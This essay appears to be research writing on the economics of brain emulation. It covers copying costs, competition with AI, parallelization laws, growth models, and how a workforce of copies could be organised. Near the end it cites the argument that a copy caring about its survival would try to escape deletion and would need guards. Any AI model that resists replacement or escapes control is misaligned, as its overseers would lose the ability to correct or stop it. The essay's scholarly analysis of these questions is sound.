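To reach $30 an hour, a model would have to leave out most of the brain's individual synapses. Engineers could try to build one by distillation, which means training a small neural network to imitate a larger system. djbinder thinks this could work for a few seconds of behavior but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over months. The training data might have to include years of an emulation's life. At k = 5, each year would take about ten weeks to run and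 cost $70 million on the memo's hardware, although the owner could spread this cost over all later copies.

A network trained only on what a person says and does may also learn the wrong thing. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A contract lawyer's work might not suffer from a made-up memory, but it would suffer from made-up expertise. Carlsmith's figures are much better evidence that a program with human-level abilities could be cheap than that a copy of a particular person could be.

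### When another copy pays for itself

Hourly cost determines whether anyone would make copies. In Hanson's account, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be copied again if the new copy can earn enough to pay for its hardware and have a life worth living. The copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $200 an hour and a copy costs $30 an hour to run. At that wage, each new copy earns $170 an hour more than it costs, so the emulation has a reason to keep copying itself. As more copies enter the trade, the wage falls, and copying stops when it reaches the lowest wage the next copy would accept. If a copy instead costs $8,000 an hour to run, even the first one loses money, and lawyers' wages stay where they are.

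One willing emulation is enough to start the process. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to make copies for so little pay, but the few who agreed would supply the whole market, and many of those lawyers might be copies of the same person. Hanson expects the total number of contract lawyers to rise while many of the existing ones lose their jobs. The same would happen in other trades, even those no emulated person had trained for, since a copy could also borrow money for its training.

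The supply of hardware would slow this down. At 15 GPUs per copy, 2.7 million copies would use every AI chip in the memo's 2026 stock. If the copies were still earning $200 an hour, their owners would bid against each other for GPUs, and the rental price per GPU could rise from $2 to about $13 an hour before copying became unprofitable. Most of the gain would go to the chips' owners until factories made enough chips to meet demand. Hanson also expects early emulations to lack capable bodies, and he notes that jobs differ and take time to learn. A family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep wages up and recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge far more than an extra copy costs them.

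Falling hardware costs threaten human workers because once a copy can do a job for less than a person needs to live on, that person can't win the job back by accepting lower pay. Hanson still expects total wealth to rise, and argues that people would do better to accept emulations, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. The new wealth would help people who owned a share of it or received some of the tax, but people with only their labor to sell would depend on how others chose to divide it.

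### One fast mind or several slower ones

An emulation needs the same memory at any speed up to its ceiling, so one copy at k = 5 can do five hours of thinking per clock hour for much less money than five copies at human speed. Both options require about the same amount of arithmetic, but the five copies need five times the memory. On the memo's figures, the five copies would take 100,000 GPUs and cost $200,000 an hour, compared with $40,000 an hour for the single copy.

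Copies can't easily share computer memory. An ordinary AI model's connection strengths stay fixed while it works, so a server can keep one set in memory and use it to answer many requests at once. An emulation changes its synapses as it learns, so two copies could share less and less of their data as they diverged.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson applied the same distinction between arithmetic and memory to very slow minds. Halving an emulation's speed halves its computing cost but leaves its memory cost unchanged. Slowing down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost, and very little after that. Hanson estimated from the prices of computing and storage that the switch would happen between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At that speed, a mind running since the beginning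 of the universe would have experienced about a year.

In the memo's design, memory is already the main cost at human speed. Part of the disagreement is about the kind of memory. A fast emulation has to keep its synapses in the expensive memory attached to each GPU, but a very slow one could keep them on disks. At the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing two petabytes costs about $55 an hour, compared with $40,000 an hour for GPUs. The rest depends on how much computing and memory a brain needs, which neither Hanson nor djbinder can settle.

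Copies that aren't running would also be cheap to store. By the memo's estimates for large storage systems, the disks for one saved copy would cost roughly $20,000 to $100,000, less than half of Sotala's figure for raising an American child. An owner could keep a trained lawyer and a trained chemist on disk and load whichever one the next job needed. The premise that copying a trained mind is cheap is therefore much better supported than the idea that its work would be cheap.

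### Competition from purpose-built AI

An emulation's main competitors might be AI systems designed for a job rather than human workers. In the memo, djbinder argues that these systems will do the job far more cheaply than an emulation. He estimates that one running instance of a leading AI model takes 8 to 16 H100s, so the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances, or 200 if future models need 100 GPUs each. An AI model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, whereas an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, costing roughly a million times as much. djbinder admits that not all of these comparisons are like for like, and the last one doesn't account for the quality of the documents.

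More generally, evolution had to build brains from living cells, and much of a brain's activity goes to functions like controlling a body, which a contract lawyer's desk work hardly uses. An accurate emulation would copy that inefficiency, but engineers who build an AI model can leave such functions out.

Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report on this research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of how many requests each chip can handle at once. In a test with a real AI model, one of the newest chips handled only about half as many as predicted. Some of the gain comes from larger and faster memory and better links between chips, which would also help emulations.

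Demand for AI could keep these chips expensive. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An emulation's owner would have to outbid AI companies that can earn far more from each GPU.

A defender of emulation could answer that AI might stop short of human ability. Hanson's 1994 argument depended on this, since he supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be so hard that people would learn to copy brains first. This now looks much less likely than it did then. Satariano and colleagues report that an AI system passed the bar exam in 2023, and that in May 2026 another solved a mathematical problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years. Passing an exam isn't the same as practising law, but emulations would have a market only if AI stalled for decades.

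Governments might also halt AI development as too dangerous. Emulations would then compete mainly with human workers, and chips that AI companies no longer needed might become cheap. djbinder considers this the best case for emulation but gives it only about a 1% chance, guessing a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that politics would allow such a ban. Even with a ban, a copy would have to become about 40 times cheaper to match a $200 worker.

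Defenders of emulation can still argue that some work needs a particular person whose judgement or values others already trust. Price matters less for such work, because an AI model can't offer the same thing. But the copy would have to be accurate enough to deserve the same trust. djbinder warns that small errors in how an emulation's synapses change could affect it like long-term drug use, leaving someone recognisably similar but with a different personality and way of learning. Such changes might take months to show, so the people relying on the copy would need to observe it for a long time, at $40,000 an hour, before they could safely make a thousand more.

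## Mathematical models of dividing work among copies

A thousand copies of one person might get a thousand times as much done as a single copy, or hardly any more, depending on how the work divides. A few simple models show how far the gain can fall short of a thousandfold. They begin with a single problem, then cover research as a whole, and then an economy that spends part of its output on making more copies.

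### One problem and a thousand workers

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to the hardware of a single mind, also applies to a group of copies that share one problem. The speedup is 1 / ((1 − f) + f / N), where f is the share of the work that divides freely and N is the number of copies. With f = 0.95, 1,000 copies are about 20 times as fast as one, and 100 copies are already about 17 times as fast. A problem that would take one copy 1,000 hours contains 50 hours of serial work. A thousand copies finish the other 950 hours of work in just under an hour, but only one of them can work during the remaining 50 hours.

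Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without writing down an equation. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", or managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. A group of copies would have housekeeping too, since someone has to divide up the problem, read the results and decide what to do next.

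Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three physics simulations that his group at Sandia National Laboratories ran on 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, so the results seemed to contradict Amdahl's law.

He got these numbers by letting the problem grow. People who get a bigger computer seldom use it to run the same simulation in less time. They run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, and the extra detail adds mostly parallel work, while serial jobs such as loading the program take as long as before. If s is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speedup over a single processor is

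N − (N − 1) × s.

With N = 1,000 and s = 0.05, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of about 950, compared with 20 from Amdahl's. The two laws still agree. As *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, Gustafson measures the serial share against the running time on many processors. A single processor would take about 950 times as long to solve the enlarged problem, and the serial part would take only about 0.005% of that time. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 950.

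The relevant calculation depends on what people want from the copies. A patient waiting for one particular drug needs a fixed problem solved sooner, so Amdahl's figure of 20 applies. A law firm with an endless backlog of contracts is closer to Gustafson's case.

The claim about copies relies on an even easier case, in which the problems are separate. Suppose there are 1,000 problems and each takes a person 1,000 hours. One copy would need a million hours to solve them all, while 1,000 copies would need 1,000 hours. Throughput rises 1,000-fold, but each problem still takes 1,000 hours.

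### Why copies can't replace speed

Suppose a discovery depends on ten steps, each of which takes a person a year and needs the result of the previous step. One copy at human speed finishes in ten years. A thousand copies also take ten years, because none of them can start a step until the previous one is done. A single mind running at ten times human speed (k = 10) finishes in one year.

With a thousand such chains, a thousand copies at human speed finish them all together at the end of year ten. A single mind at k = 1,000 that takes the chains one at a time also finishes the last one at the end of year ten. But it finishes the first within four days and half of them within five years, and it can use what it learned from the early chains in the later ones.

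A fast mind can do parallel tasks one after another, but slow copies can't split up serial work, because each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* adds that a group has more communication overhead, and that a fast mind could match some of a group's diversity by trying different approaches at different times.

Copies can shorten a step that involves trial and error. Suppose a step has ten equally promising approaches and only one works. One worker testing them in turn needs 5.5 tests on average, whereas ten copies can test them all at once. If every step in the chain is like this, ten copies finish the chain 5.5 times as fast as one, on average. An eleventh copy adds nothing. Somebody also has to assign the approaches, since identical minds would tend to pick the same one first.

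Most research projects contain many chains of dependent steps. A project to improve how industrial robots recognise objects might have 50 researchers, each with a subtopic that takes ten steps. Fifty copies could work on all the subtopics at once and finish in the time ten steps take. Five hundred copies would take just as long. In general, the useful number of copies is roughly the total work divided by the length of the longest chain. People mostly rely on intuition when they argue about whether a whole field of science has enough parallel work to occupy a million copies.

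Amdahl's law also limits the gain from running minds faster. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern imagines using a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes during one day outside. Programmers could come out the next day with a year's worth of new features, but others would still have to test them in the real world and deliver them to customers. If such outside steps take up 20% of a project's time, running the rest 365 times faster (k = 365) makes the whole project only 4.9 times faster.

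Gwern thinks an emulation would cope better than a person in the room. It could use the internet, and although a page that loads in one second would take six minutes of its own time, it could work on another task while it waited. He compares this to computer makers adding more cores when they could no longer raise the clock speed of their chips. If one task can't go any faster, one might as well do many tasks more slowly. This is very close to the argument for running copies once an emulation has reached its maximum speed.

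Copies have a large advantage over a human team when a problem takes a long time to understand. In the online debate about emulation, one participant pointed out that a thousand people would each have to learn the problem before they could help, which favours a single fast mind. Another replied that one emulation could study the problem on fast, expensive hardware and then be copied many times onto cheaper, slower machines. The table compares these options for a problem that takes 1,000 hours to understand, followed by 10,000 hours of work that can be divided freely.

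| Workforce | Clock hours | Total hours of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who each learn the problem | 1,010 | 1,010,000 |
| One emulation learns it at human speed, then 1,000 copies work | 1,010 | 11,000 |
| One emulation learns it at k = 10, then 1,000 copies work at human speed | 110 | 11,000 |
| One emulation does everything at k = 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |

Copying after the study period removes 99% of the thinking that the human team would have to do. It doesn't help with anything the copies learn afterwards, which they have to explain to each other like any other colleagues.

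### Research as a whole

Nobody can list all the chains in a science. Economists instead describe research with an equation that leaves out the individual problems:

**growth of knowledge = δ × L^λ × A^φ**

A is the stock of useful knowledge, often measured by how much people can produce with given resources. The left-hand side is how much A rises in a year. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the overall pace and makes the units match.

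The exponent λ is again the parallel penalty. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 41%. Epoch AI uses the same parameter in a model of chip research to measure how much research efforts crowd each other out.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. A positive φ means that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, while a negative φ means that each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. If φ = 1, a constant number of researchers increases knowledge by a constant percentage each year. If φ is lower, that percentage shrinks over time unless the number of researchers grows.

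Suppose that copies increase L 1,000-fold. With λ = 0.5, effective research effort rises about 32-fold, and with λ = 0.75 it rises about 178-fold. Modelers have used values of λ as low as 0.4, which would make the rise about 16-fold.

Running the whole team faster avoids this penalty, at least when the work is only thinking. A team at k = 5 does everything five times as fast, including reading each other's results, so its rate of progress is proportional to k × N^λ. On hardware that could run either 1,000 copies at human speed or 200 at k = 5, the faster team makes more than twice as much progress when λ = 0.5. This strengthens the case for running copies near their maximum speed before adding more.

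If φ is below 1, even a huge one-time increase in the number of researchers speeds up the growth of knowledge only temporarily. For example, if φ = 0, λ = 0.5 and knowledge was growing by 2% a year, a 1,000-fold increase in L raises growth to 63% in the first year. Knowledge then increases by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, and growth is back to 2% after about 48 years. By then knowledge is 32 times its starting level, whereas without the copies it would only have doubled.

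The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a parallel penalty in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model forecasts how AI systems might speed up AI research, so its estimates don't transfer directly to emulated people, but it treats extra workers in much the same way. It adds up the coding work of humans and AI systems and raises the total to the power of λ, which is about 0.5 by default. Its median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI tools multiplied coding labor by 1.8, which the penalty reduces to 1.34.

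The model then multiplies the rate of experiments by "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions and learning from results. The forecasters assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. An owner can choose whom to copy, and so could replace median researchers with copies of one at the 99.9th percentile. Because taste is outside the penalised term, this would have the same effect, before any other limit applies, as having about 14 times as many median researchers. The figure of 3.7 is uncertain, and the forecasters say that many of the model's values are guesses.

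### Inputs that copying doesn't supply

Research needs laboratories, materials and computer time as well as thought. More copies add only thought, so the other inputs may limit their progress even if the copies never duplicate each other's work.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Let T be the amount of effective thinking and E the amount of experimental equipment, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, research output is

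1 / (0.5 / T + 0.5 / E).

If E stays at 1 and T rises to 10, output rises to 1.8. With T = 1,000, output is just under 2. Raising it above 2 requires more equipment, no matter how much thinking is done.

A small change in the elasticity greatly changes this ceiling. In the table, equipment stays fixed and has the same weight as thinking. When λ = 0.5, having 1,000 times as many researchers increases effective thinking 32-fold.

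| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 32 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 4.5 | 13 | 87 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 32 | No limit |

The AI Futures model uses an elasticity of about 0.87 between coding labor and the computing power for experiments. Its weights aren't necessarily equal, so the table only illustrates how sensitive such a model is. The forecasters are very unsure about the ceiling, with a 90% range of 2-fold to about 200-fold for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research. Even where the ceiling is high, output approaches it slowly as copies are added. With an elasticity of 0.87 and λ = 0.5, it takes a million times as many workers to raise output 13-fold.

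The elasticity may not be fixed. A group with plenty of thinkers and few laboratories could spend longer designing each experiment, or move to topics that need fewer experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives this shift as a reason progress might be faster than the model predicts. A commenter on the model argued instead that people acquire research taste by seeing how experiments turn out, so the return on extra thinking falls sharply until more results come in. That drop could come quickly in drug research and might never come in mathematics.

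### When copies pay for more copies

The models so far take the number of copies as given. But if copies earn more than they cost, their owners can use the profit to make more of them, and L keeps growing. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky explores the consequences by imagining a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person, including their skills and memories, at some cost per copy.

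Karnofsky's argument uses a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Economic models with the whole loop predict that growth will speed up over time. Karnofsky thinks they fit the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that this is disputed. Over the last few hundred years, growth has instead been roughly constant. He attributes the change to people in richer countries having fewer children, so that higher output no longer led to a larger population. A machine that turned output directly into skilled adults would let higher output increase the population again.

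In Karnofsky's numerical example, a hundred people each produce one unit of resources a year, and it takes ten units to make one new copy. Together they also have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. The table continues the example over later years, starting from an output of 100 in year 1. Where copies contribute ideas, λ = 1 means the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population.

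| Version of the economy | Output in year 10 | Year 15 | Year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas but no copies | 155 | 198 | 229 |
| Copies but no new ideas | 236 | 380 | 505 |
| Copies and ideas, λ = 1, φ = 1 | 607 | 6,430 | 404,000 |
| Copies and ideas, λ = 0.5, φ = 1 | 503 | 2,100 | 7,520 |
| Copies and ideas, λ = 0.5, φ = 0 | 442 | 1,300 | 2,830 |

Even without new ideas, copying makes the economy grow by 10% a year because output buys more workers. Hanson's contract lawyers multiply in this way, with each new copy paying for its own hardware. This growth is fast, but it accelerates only if new ideas keep raising productivity, so that each worker pays for more copies than before. It accelerates faster if the copies have ideas too.

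The parallel penalty makes an enormous difference by year 18, but even the last version of the economy would eventually explode, because each new copy in the example produces as much as the one before, lasts forever and costs nothing to run. A real copy would have running costs, and at the LessWrong memo's price of $8,000 for an hour of work worth $200, the loop would never start.

Limited resources could also stop it. Suppose that output is proportional to A × L^(1 − α), where α reflects the importance of something that copying can't supply, such as land or energy. Each extra copy then has less to work with, and new ideas have to make up for the loss. In the research equation, steady growth requires knowledge to rise in proportion to L^(λ / (1 − φ)). A larger population therefore produces more per copy, and growth accelerates, only if

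λ / (1 − φ) > α.

With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, this is true for any φ above about −0.67. So growth can be explosive even with a severe parallel penalty, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Karnofsky similarly says in a footnote that a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

The condition is stricter if the copies can't get more hardware. Their number can then grow only as better software lets the same chips run more of them. If the number of copies is proportional to the quality of the software, progress accelerates only if λ / (1 − φ) is greater than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same test to AI systems and concludes that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort it requires has been growing, which would allow acceleration.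 It also describes a fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle, since that limits how many experiments can run at once. Davidson and Houlden's later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), includes diminishing returns to parallel labor as a separate assumption.

Karnofsky imagines the Duplicator, a machine that makes copies of whole people, including their bodies. He expects that an economy with this machine could double every year or even every month, compared with every few decades now, until it ran into limits such as the available energy or number of atoms. His argument that copying would speed up growth is convincing. The size of the speedup depends on whether copies can do nearly everything the economy needs, and the Duplicator's copies can because they are whole people with bodies.

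### Weak links

Emulations would not be able to do everything at first. Early ones would probably lack good bodies, as Hanson expected, and laws or customers might reserve some jobs for humans. Economists such as Charles Jones call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links".

The fixed-input formula shows what weak links do to an economy. Suppose that output depends on many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Copies take over a share s of the tasks and do g times as much of each, while the other tasks stay as they were. Output then rises by a factor of

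1 / ((1 − s) + s / g).

This is Amdahl's law again, except that the tasks copies can't do take the place of the serial work. If copies do unlimited work on 95% of the tasks, total output rises 20-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of one third, which the AI Futures model uses for different coding tasks, it rises only about 4.5-fold.

The calculation leaves out what happens to the people whose jobs the copies take. If they could all move into the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and with an elasticity of 0.5 total output would rise 400-fold instead of 20-fold. But a displaced lawyer can't immediately become a nurse or an electrician. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this friction in a model of the US economy where displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the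 mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. The model covers AI systems that gradually take over more cognitive tasks, so this figure is weak evidence about a world that already has working emulations.

Weak links therefore make an explosion smaller or later, and they stop it only if some essential task never becomes easier. A large population of copies would have a strong incentive to work on the tasks holding it back, for example by designing robots. Progress would then depend on how quickly the copies could remove successive bottlenecks, each of which might involve long chains of building and testing.

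### A ceiling on useful researchers

The research equation assumes that λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Enough researchers could therefore make any discovery arbitrarily quickly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this assumption implausible.

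Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. The research equation has no such limit. With λ = 0.5, it implies that if 100 engineers could do the job in a year, about 280 billion could do it in ten minutes.

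He proposes replacing L with the research effort available or the effort that existing methods can use, whichever is smaller. He calls these methods "parallelization technology". In the factory, an accurate simulator would be one such method, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Better methods raise the amount of effort that can be used, but improving them is itself research and takes time.

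If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, extra researchers may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Historical estimates of λ may therefore be of little use for populations thousands of times larger, and the usual case for an intelligence explosion is incomplete without an estimate of how fast the ceiling rises.

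Trammell writes about AI researchers, but much of his argument also applies to emulations. He expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI systems replace human researchers, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and need no training. Copies of an emulation would have this advantage too, but they would also share one person's blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. AI developers may eventually be able to train more varied systems, while an owner of emulations could get variety more directly by scanning several people.

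Nobody knows where the ceiling on parallel work is for any field of research. Trammell suggests looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring their progress over a short, fixed period. Keeping the period short distinguishes the losses due to parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. Researchers could then see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

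## Scenario analysis of a workforce made of copies

How much a workforce of copies could do depends partly on the useful share e, the value of a copy's hour relative to a human's. Scenario analysis gives reasons why e might be above or below 1. It involves starting with known facts about people and markets, such as that people get tired and employers prefer cheaper workers, and working out what would change if anyone could copy a worker.

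Hanson argues that such facts might still apply. If engineers can port a brain without understanding its larger organisation, they can't redesign it much either, so emulated workers would keep ordinary human abilities and motives. That is a sensible starting point, but no society of copies exists to check the conclusions against. Scenario analysis can more easily show that a mechanism is possible than how large its effect would be.

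### Why a copy's hour might be worth more

Copying spreads training time over the whole group, just as it spreads the time needed to understand a problem. If a new specialty takes 20,000 hours to learn, that comes to 200 hours per copy for a hundred copies. This doesn't by itself raise e, which compares workers of equal skill, but it makes teaching a skill worthwhile even if few people would spend ten years learning it.

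Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copying to improve training as well. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, and use the best as the starting point for the next round. Schools can't compare teaching methods this cleanly, because no two pupils start out identical. Karnofsky describes a smaller version in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, where a person makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill and then copies only the most successful one. If 100 copies practise for 1,000 hours each and the owner makes 1,000 copies of the best, the search adds up to 100 hours of practice per worker. Hanson mentions, however, that an emulation might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years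 of experience, so owners might have to go back to backups from a younger age.

Shulman proposes getting more work out of a trained emulation by repeatedly restarting it from a rested state, so that no copy has to work while tired or needs to sleep. The owner regularly saves the emulation's state and identifies the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner loads a copy of the state from that moment, has it do the task, then deletes it and uses the hardware to run a fresh copy for the next task. For a longer job, one copy first learns what the job requires, and the owner then takes a new snapshot and uses it for the subtasks.

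Shulman thinks that using a succession of fresh copies might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Much of that gain could come from using the hardware for all 168 hours of the week, which provides 4.2 times as many working hours as a 40-hour worker. Compared with a copy that already works 100 hours a week, the gain in hours is only about 1.7-fold, and any further gain has to come from better work in each hour. Shulman cites research on fatigue in hospital staff and computer workers, but it is hard to infer from this how much better a contract lawyer's best hour is than her average one.

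In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies can retire when their work is done instead of being deleted. Karnofsky takes up this idea with his "temporary" digital people, who finish a task and then live on pleasantly at a very low speed, which costs little. He thinks this prospect would make some people more comfortable with copying themselves for a single job.

For some jobs, being able to erase a copy's memories would be valuable. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a digital mind could inspect a private computer with full access, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. A human inspector can't forget on demand, so an hour of a copy's work on such jobs could be worth far more than an hour of a human's.

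### One working day

In one scenario, a contract lawyer has a hundred contracts from one client, each needing seven hours of work. Her emulation starts the day rested and spends an hour reading about the client's business. The owner then saves its state and starts a hundred copies, one for each contract. The copies finish all the contracts seven hours later.

The team has spent 701 hours thinking. One person would have needed about 88 eight-hour days for the same work. A hundred human lawyers could also have finished in a day, but they would have spent 800 hours in total because each would have had to read about the client. At k = 5, the copies' day takes 96 minutes of clock time. On the LessWrong memo's hardware, the run would occupy two million H100s, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and cost about $5.6 million, or $56,000 per contract.

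By evening, the hundred lawyers each remember a different afternoon. One may have noticed that the client's standard warranty conflicts with a new law, which the others would want to know. The owner can save all hundred minds, but has no known way to combine them into one lawyer who remembers every contract. The owner therefore has the following choices for the next morning.

| What the owner does | What the next day's copies remember | What it requires |
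|---|---|---|
| Reloads the morning's saved state | Nothing from the seven hours of contract work | Deleting or retiring all 100 copies |
| Keeps one copy and duplicates it | One contract | Deleting or retiring 99 copies |
| Keeps all 100 copies | One contract each, all different | Time for 100 copies to rest |
| Has one copy read the others' reports, then duplicates it | One contract, and whatever the reports contain | About eight hours of reading first |

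The last row assumes a report takes five minutes to read. If all hundred copies read each other's reports instead, this takes 825 hours in total, more than they spent on the contracts. Reading once and then copying the reader is therefore an advantage over a human firm. But the reading is serial work that grows with the team, and with 1,000 copies it takes 83 hours. Summaries would shorten it but might leave out a detail that someone later needs.

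Reloading a team's state from the morning works well if tomorrow's contracts have nothing to do with today's. In the comments on a 2016 Econlib review of his book, a reader asked Hanson why anyone would keep an emulation running after it had finished its task. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A team that restarts from the same state every morning loses what it learned the day before.

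Retirement would also be expensive. At the memo's prices, the disks for a hundred retired copies would cost $2 million to $10 million, possibly more than the day's work. Storing only how each copy differs from the morning's state might be much cheaper, since the copies have had just seven hours to diverge.

### Merging what the copies learned

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) says that most earlier writers assumed copies would stay separate. It proposes joining minds through artificial connections, so that anything one mind can consciously recall becomes available to the others. This would help most when nobody knows what to ask. For example, an economist and a physicist might each know half of an important connection between their fields, and reports would bring the halves together only if one of them already suspected that the other's half was relevant.

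One route is to link living brains. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibers, and Sotala and Valpola expect that joining two people's brains would take at least millions of connections. When they wrote, implants provided hundreds at most. Two joined brains would probably become a single mind with one focus of attention, which would not help a team that needs to read a hundred contracts at once.

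Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension that grows together with a person's brain over months or years and can then connect to other people's extensions. It might support several trains of conscious thought that draw on one shared memory. They assume that the whole cortex runs on variations of one basic algorithm, though they acknowledge that this is much debated.

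Emulations would remove the biological obstacles. Adding a connection between two emulated brains might be no different from adding one within a single brain. Copies of one person should also be easier to merge than strangers, because they start with the same synapses and software could compare the copies synapse by synapse. But each synapse probably helps to store many memories, so adding up the changes from a hundred copies could damage what each one learned. In Sotala and Valpola's design, all the trains of thought share one set of synapses while they run. Copies on separate machines would have to exchange synaptic changes constantly to do this, and would lose the independence that makes them easy to run side by side.

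The proposal is still speculative. Sotala and Valpola say they gloss over most implementation details, and that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave the resulting mind sane. Ten years later, Carboncopies' *May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) still presented merging as something that might become possible once emulation exists. Hanson expects merging only after people understand the brain's larger organisation well enough to modify it substantially, and he thinks the era of plain emulations would be over by then.

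Even a safe way to merge copies would have limited use in some professions. If a lawyer's copies had worked for rival clients, merging them would break confidentiality. For long projects, a team of copies would therefore depend on reports and meetings much as people do, although its members would understand each other unusually well.

### Thinking alike and drifting apart

A hundred copies of one lawyer share her blind spots. Suppose that the same difficult clause appears in a hundred contracts and that any given lawyer has a 5% chance of misreading it. A hundred different lawyers would get about five contracts wrong. If copies always make the same mistakes, there is a 95% chance that all hundred contracts are right and a 5% chance that all hundred are wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but getting all hundred contracts wrong could ruin the client.

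Second opinions also lose value when they come from copies. A second lawyer with independent judgement would cut the share of faulty contracts from 5% to 0.25%, while a second copy might not reduce it at all. Real copies would fall between these extremes, and experiments on AI models can measure how often identical minds make the same mistakes.

Hanson expected this similarity to hurt copies in creative trades, but he thought some variety would return on its own, because a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. As evidence, he says identical twins who live together differ much more than twins who grow up apart, but he gives no source.

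As copies grow less alike, a client who trusts one has less reason to trust another that has spent ten years on different work. The copies' interests may also diverge. Hanson imagined that some families of copies would be very loyal while others fought constantly, and Sotala warns that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now. Restoring an old saved state would bring back the original loyalties, but it would also erase the variety and experience the copies had gained.

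This scenario also requires copies that accept deletion. Hanson writes that some people would see deletion as death, while others would find it little worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman acknowledges, the survey asked only about a person's successors. A copy deleted at five o'clock has no successor who remembers its afternoon, since the other copies spent that time on something else.

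According to Shulman, a copy that cared about its own survival would rather escape than be replaced. Its owner would have to pay for guards and would get little good work from a copy that was planning to escape.

### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks competition would favour copies who don't mind deletion. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some might do this because they believe they survive as long as another copy does. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments.

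A workforce made of copies could use saved states and experiments in training without resistance from its members. It could also keep their values fixed by exhaustively testing the loyalties of one saved mind, running as many copies as needed, and replacing each copy before experience changed its views. The members could then rely on each other without contracts or courts.

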